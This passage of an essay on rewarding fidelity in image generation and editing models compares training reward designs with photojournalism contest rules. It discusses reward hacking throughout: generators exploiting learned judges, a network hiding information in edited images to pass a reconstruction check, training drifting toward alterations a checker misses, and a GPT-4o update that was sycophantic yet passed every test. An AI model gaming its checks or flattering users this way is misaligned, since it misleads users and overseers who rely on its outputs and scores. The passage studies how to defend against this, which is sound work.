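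It was no better overall than using no detectors, but more of its wins were for faithfulness (16 percent against 9) and clean text (9 percent against 3). Averaging the weights of the two trained models gave the best result, 66.0 percent. Human voters on the Arena site then raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 69 points, which corresponds to preferring the new version about 60 percent of the time. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

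A minimum score that is easy to reach for an apple on a table could be impossible for a crowded street. Ba and colleagues therefore set separate targets for each prompt, and their generator improved on both of their most reliable reward models for 48 percent of prompts. With four ordinary weighted sums, the figure was 26 to 30 percent. Human judges preferred the images made with separate targets to those made with one of the weighted sums 80 percent of the time.

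But by CLIP's score, the new generator's images matched the prompt better than the starting model's for only 44 percent of prompts. The method drops reward models that show signs of hacking, and Ba and colleagues classed CLIP as weak because it predicts human preferences poorly. A score that measures only fidelity will often predict preferences poorly, so a developer who wants to set a minimum level of fidelity shouldn't choose the measure by how well it predicts what people like.

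### Comparing an edit with its source

World Press Photo's analysts lay an entry over its camera file to compare the two. Image editors can be trained with the same kind of comparison, because the source image is always available. *CoCoEdit* trained two open editors this way and tested them against versions trained with Edit-R1, an earlier method that relies on a vision-language model's score. PSNR measures accuracy outside the region that the instruction covers, and higher is better. LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference, and lower is better.

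| Editor | Editing score | PSNR outside the edit | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 | 0.150 |
| With Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 | 0.214 |
| With CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 | 0.139 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 | 0.185 |
| With Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 | 0.214 |
| With CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 | 0.162 |

For FLUX.1 Kontext, Edit-R1 raised the editing score but caused a loss of more than 5 decibels, meaning that the squared error in areas nobody asked to change more than tripled. CoCoEdit raised the editing score slightly less, but left those areas closer to the source than the original editor did. For Qwen-Image-Edit, CoCoEdit also matched Edit-R1's editing score.

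Each training example comes with a mask that marks the region to edit. When an edit succeeds, the penalty for changes outside the mask is $\max(0, d - \tau)$, where $d$ is the distance from the source and $\tau$ is a tolerance, so small deviations are not penalized. When an edit fails, a second penalty applies if the marked region has changed too little. With equal weights on editing and similarity, the editor ended up making no edits, and the researchers had to reduce the similarity weight to 0.2. *Trust Your Critic* reports that its first reward also led to copies of the source. A reweighted version improved the edits but gave too little weight to consistency, and only a third formula balanced the two.

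A mask protects only the area outside it, so if the instruction is to change a shirt, the software could also alter the badge on it without penalty. Edits to a whole picture have no unedited region to compare, and CoCoEdit leaves them out of its training data.

*UniRL-Zero* (2025) avoids masks by training the model to reverse its own edits. For example, the model adds a forest background, follows an instruction to remove it, and earns a reward if the result resembles the source. But the brain-scan experiment with CycleGAN showed that a network can hide the information it needs to restore the source inside the edited picture. This problem is worse when the edit removes an object, because a model that has properly erased a trash can has no way to put the same can back. The reward therefore favours leaving a trace of it.

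### Separate judges for content and tone

World Press Photo's organisers rule on changes to content, and its jury rules on changes to tone. A single similarity score can't distinguish the two, and it may even penalise a slight change in brightness more than the removal of an object. Raising every pixel by 10 levels out of 255 gives a mean squared error of 100. Erasing a can that fills 1 percent of the frame and differs from the surrounding grass by 60 levels gives an error of only 36.

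*Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses separate rewards for following the instruction and for preserving the rest of the image. The second reward combines pixel differences, local structure and a learned measure of visual similarity, but these don't separate changes in content from changes in tone. A reward closer to the professional rule would first find the brightness and colour curve that best turns the source into the output, apply it to the source, and then compare the result with the output. This comparison would show almost no difference from brightening but a clear difference where the can is missing.

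This method would miss a bystander who disappears because the whole background has turned black, since the same curve would blacken the source too. The tone judge would therefore need a rule like the journals' rule on lost information. It could, for example, measure how much detail the adjustment pushed to pure black or white. No experiment described here has tested this pair of judges, and local changes such as a darkened sky would still be hard to classify.

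Narrow judges are useful for other kinds of fidelity too. *Mage-Flow* (2026) scores lettering by having software read the words in the picture and count the wrong characters. If a sign should read "OPEN" and reads "OPFN", it scores 0.75. For aesthetic quality, it uses many specific yes-or-no questions, which it describes as less open to reward hacking than a single overall score. If a generator does learn to exploit one of the questions, a developer can see which one. Some fidelity questions still need a learned judge like *PreserveReward*, because no pixel formula can determine which changes an instruction requires.

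### A check that training never uses

Photographers prepare their entries without knowing exactly what the analysts will find, but an image generator trained on a judge's scores gets thousands of rounds of feedback from that judge. A high score from the same judge is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. Developers can keep a second judge out of training and use it to check whether fidelity has improved.

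In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the average constraint raised the small Llama model's share of safe answers by 35 percentage points according to the cost model used in training, but by only 24 according to GPT-4. With penalties on each answer, the gains were 50 and 47 points, respectively. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the second method's gain shrank much less under GPT-4's judgment. The CoCoEdit researchers kept LPIPS out of their reward so that it could serve as a separate check, and it confirmed their gains in consistency.

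A second judge can also show that a result depends on the choice of judge. In Ban and colleagues' main experiment, limiting the second checklist to strict prompts gained 3.7 points with one judge but only 0.6 with the other. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini to choose which saved version of each model to report, which probably favoured the models it rated highly.

That choice shows how a separate check gradually loses its independence. Each time a developer discards a version that fails and keeps one that passes, the check influences the final model, even though it was never part of the reward. A contest is less exposed to this problem because photographers can't keep resubmitting the same entry. Developers could limit how often they consult the check, replace it regularly, and save some human comparisons for the end. The check also has to measure the right thing, as OpenAI found when its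 GPT-4o update passed every required test, but none of them covered sycophancy.

### Edit records and separate modes

An editing model could list its changes with each output, like the record Campbell wanted from photographers. Training could reward the model when its list matches the differences found in a separate comparison of the output with the source. Conventional software can log each operation, but a generative editor usually redraws the whole frame, so it has no list of separate operations to report.

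The reward would have to penalize both omissions and false entries. If it penalized only omissions, the model could avoid the penalty by listing everything, much as an estate agent might label every photograph "digitally altered". An accurate list would still leave the picture unfaithful, and it could get separated from the image, as the caption for Voyager's Neptune picture did. The list may be most useful in training and evaluation, where developers can compare it with the picture while the two are still together.

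A developer can also avoid some conflicts by giving restoration and illustration separate modes. Newsrooms that forbid retouching in news pictures accept it in fashion pictures, and Ban and colleagues made a similar distinction on a small scale. They used a language model to label each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the checklist for unwanted additions only to the strict ones. When they applied it to every prompt, pictures lost harmless background detail, and one was left with a flat white field.

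The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the software in 89.5 percent of cases on whether a prompt was strict. About one prompt in ten would still get the wrong treatment, which matters more in restoration, where someone may rely on the result. For family photographs, scans and evidence, it would be safer to let the user choose the mode and to make restoration the default. The file should also record which mode produced it, because an illustration can look exactly like a restored photograph.

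### How large a penalty must be

Some fidelity checks are too expensive to run on every output, for example when a person has to compare two images closely. Developers could audit a sample and penalize the violations they find. If an alteration gains $g$ in reward, an audit catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $P$, the average net gain is

$$g - pP$$

If each alteration gains 0.2 and one in ten is caught, the penalty must exceed 2, ten times the gain, to remove the average benefit. If the audit also cancels the original gain, a penalty of 1.8 is enough. If it only cancels the gain, altering still gains 0.18 on average, so a veto like Ban and colleagues' works only if the detector catches most violations.

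Missed alterations lower $p$. An audit of 20 percent of outputs that spots only half of the alterations catches one in ten overall. False alarms matter as well, because faithful outputs then pay the penalty too. If a faithful output has a probability $q$ of being penalized by mistake, altering the picture stops paying when

$$P > \frac{g}{p - q}$$

| False-alarm rate $q$ | Penalty needed when $g = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$ | Average cost to a faithful output |
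| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | No penalty is enough | – |

As the rate of false alarms approaches the rate of correct detections, the penalty needed to deter unfaithful images grows quickly, and so does the harm to faithful ones. A generator could respond by avoiding features that tend to trigger false alarms, such as unusual scenes or fine texture. In that case, improving the checks helps more than increasing the penalty.

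These calculations treat the checker's errors as random, which is too optimistic. Suppose it detects 20 percent of added objects but no smoothed faces. If each kind makes up half of the alterations, the overall detection rate is still 10 percent. A penalty of 2 lowers the average reward for adding an object by 0.4, which is more than the addition gains, but smoothing a face still gains 0.2 because it is never penalised. Training will therefore shift towards smoothing, however large the penalty. Even ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' purpose-built detector, scored the flawed image higher in about one pair in five. Developers therefore need to know the detection rate for each kind of alteration and to look regularly for kinds that the checker doesn't cover.

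The training procedure can also weaken a large penalty, because the usual advantage calculation divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that with two outputs, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. In a group of 18 images that would otherwise score the same, one penalized image gets an advantage of about −4 whether the penalty is 2 or 200. If the other images' scores differ slightly, a huge penalty also makes those differences too small to matter. Liu and colleagues standardize each reward separately before adding them. A developer could then weight the standardized penalty, and raising the weight would strengthen its effect.

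### Where the analogy breaks down

A photographer who removes a lamp post risks a job, a reputation and perhaps a five-year ban from a contest. These penalties have to be severe partly because organisers check so few pictures. A training penalty doesn't have to deter a generator, because the update directly makes the penalized kind of output less likely, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to deceive. Software can also check every image for the simpler faults, whereas a person took about half an hour to screen a scientific paper by eye. Training could therefore enforce a clear rule much more thoroughly than any profession has, given that 15 to 27 percent of the checked entries failed in the contests with comparable figures.

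Even if the rules forbid only cloning by name, a photographer can work out that a new tool with the same effect is probably forbidden too. Training gives a generator only scores, so it may learn to avoid only what the checker detects. Photographers also face sanctions throughout their careers, whereas a model's training penalties stop at release, when users start making requests that the training prompts didn't cover. Developers, unlike their models, have careers and intentions, so rules about disclosure and keeping originals may apply more directly to them.

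Invented scenes have no original to compare them with. Ban and colleagues partly make up for this by comparing the trained model's image with one the starting model makes from the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a storybook illustration and the trained model's image looks more like a photograph than the starting model's does, the detector flags it. This comparison can show that training has changed the style, but not that either image is accurate. For a prompt about a real place or event, the judge still needs facts from outside the model.

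When there is no original image to compare against, a learned judge has to score fidelity, and a generator can exploit that judge as easily as one that scores appeal. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on both preference and the faithfulness checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse made the toys easier to recognize, which the checklist rewarded, but it contradicted the prompt. People hadn't checked the checklist questions, so some may have been wrong or ambiguous.

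When there is a fidelity floor, the generator can gain a lot from a judge's errors. Suppose an image has a true fidelity of 0.75, the floor is 0.8, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The image passes about 16 percent of the time. Among 18 such images with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 96 percent, and only those that pass earn any reward for appeal. The generator would learn little from purely random errors, but a judge's errors usually depend on something in the picture, and training makes that feature more common. Setting the floor above the fidelity that users need leaves some room for error.

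Training an image generator only for faithfulness can make its pictures less appealing. When Ban and colleagues did this, their generator lost to the starting model in 63 percent of comparisons, and its pictures had washed-out detail. In the earlier *Arena-T2I Hard*, they had found that training on faithfulness alone raised the faithfulness score by 8 percent but didn't improve either preference score. Scientific journals accept an ugly gel because readers need the evidence, but someone who wants a birthday card doesn't need that restraint. Even for someone restoring a photograph, the safest output may be the damaged picture they started with.
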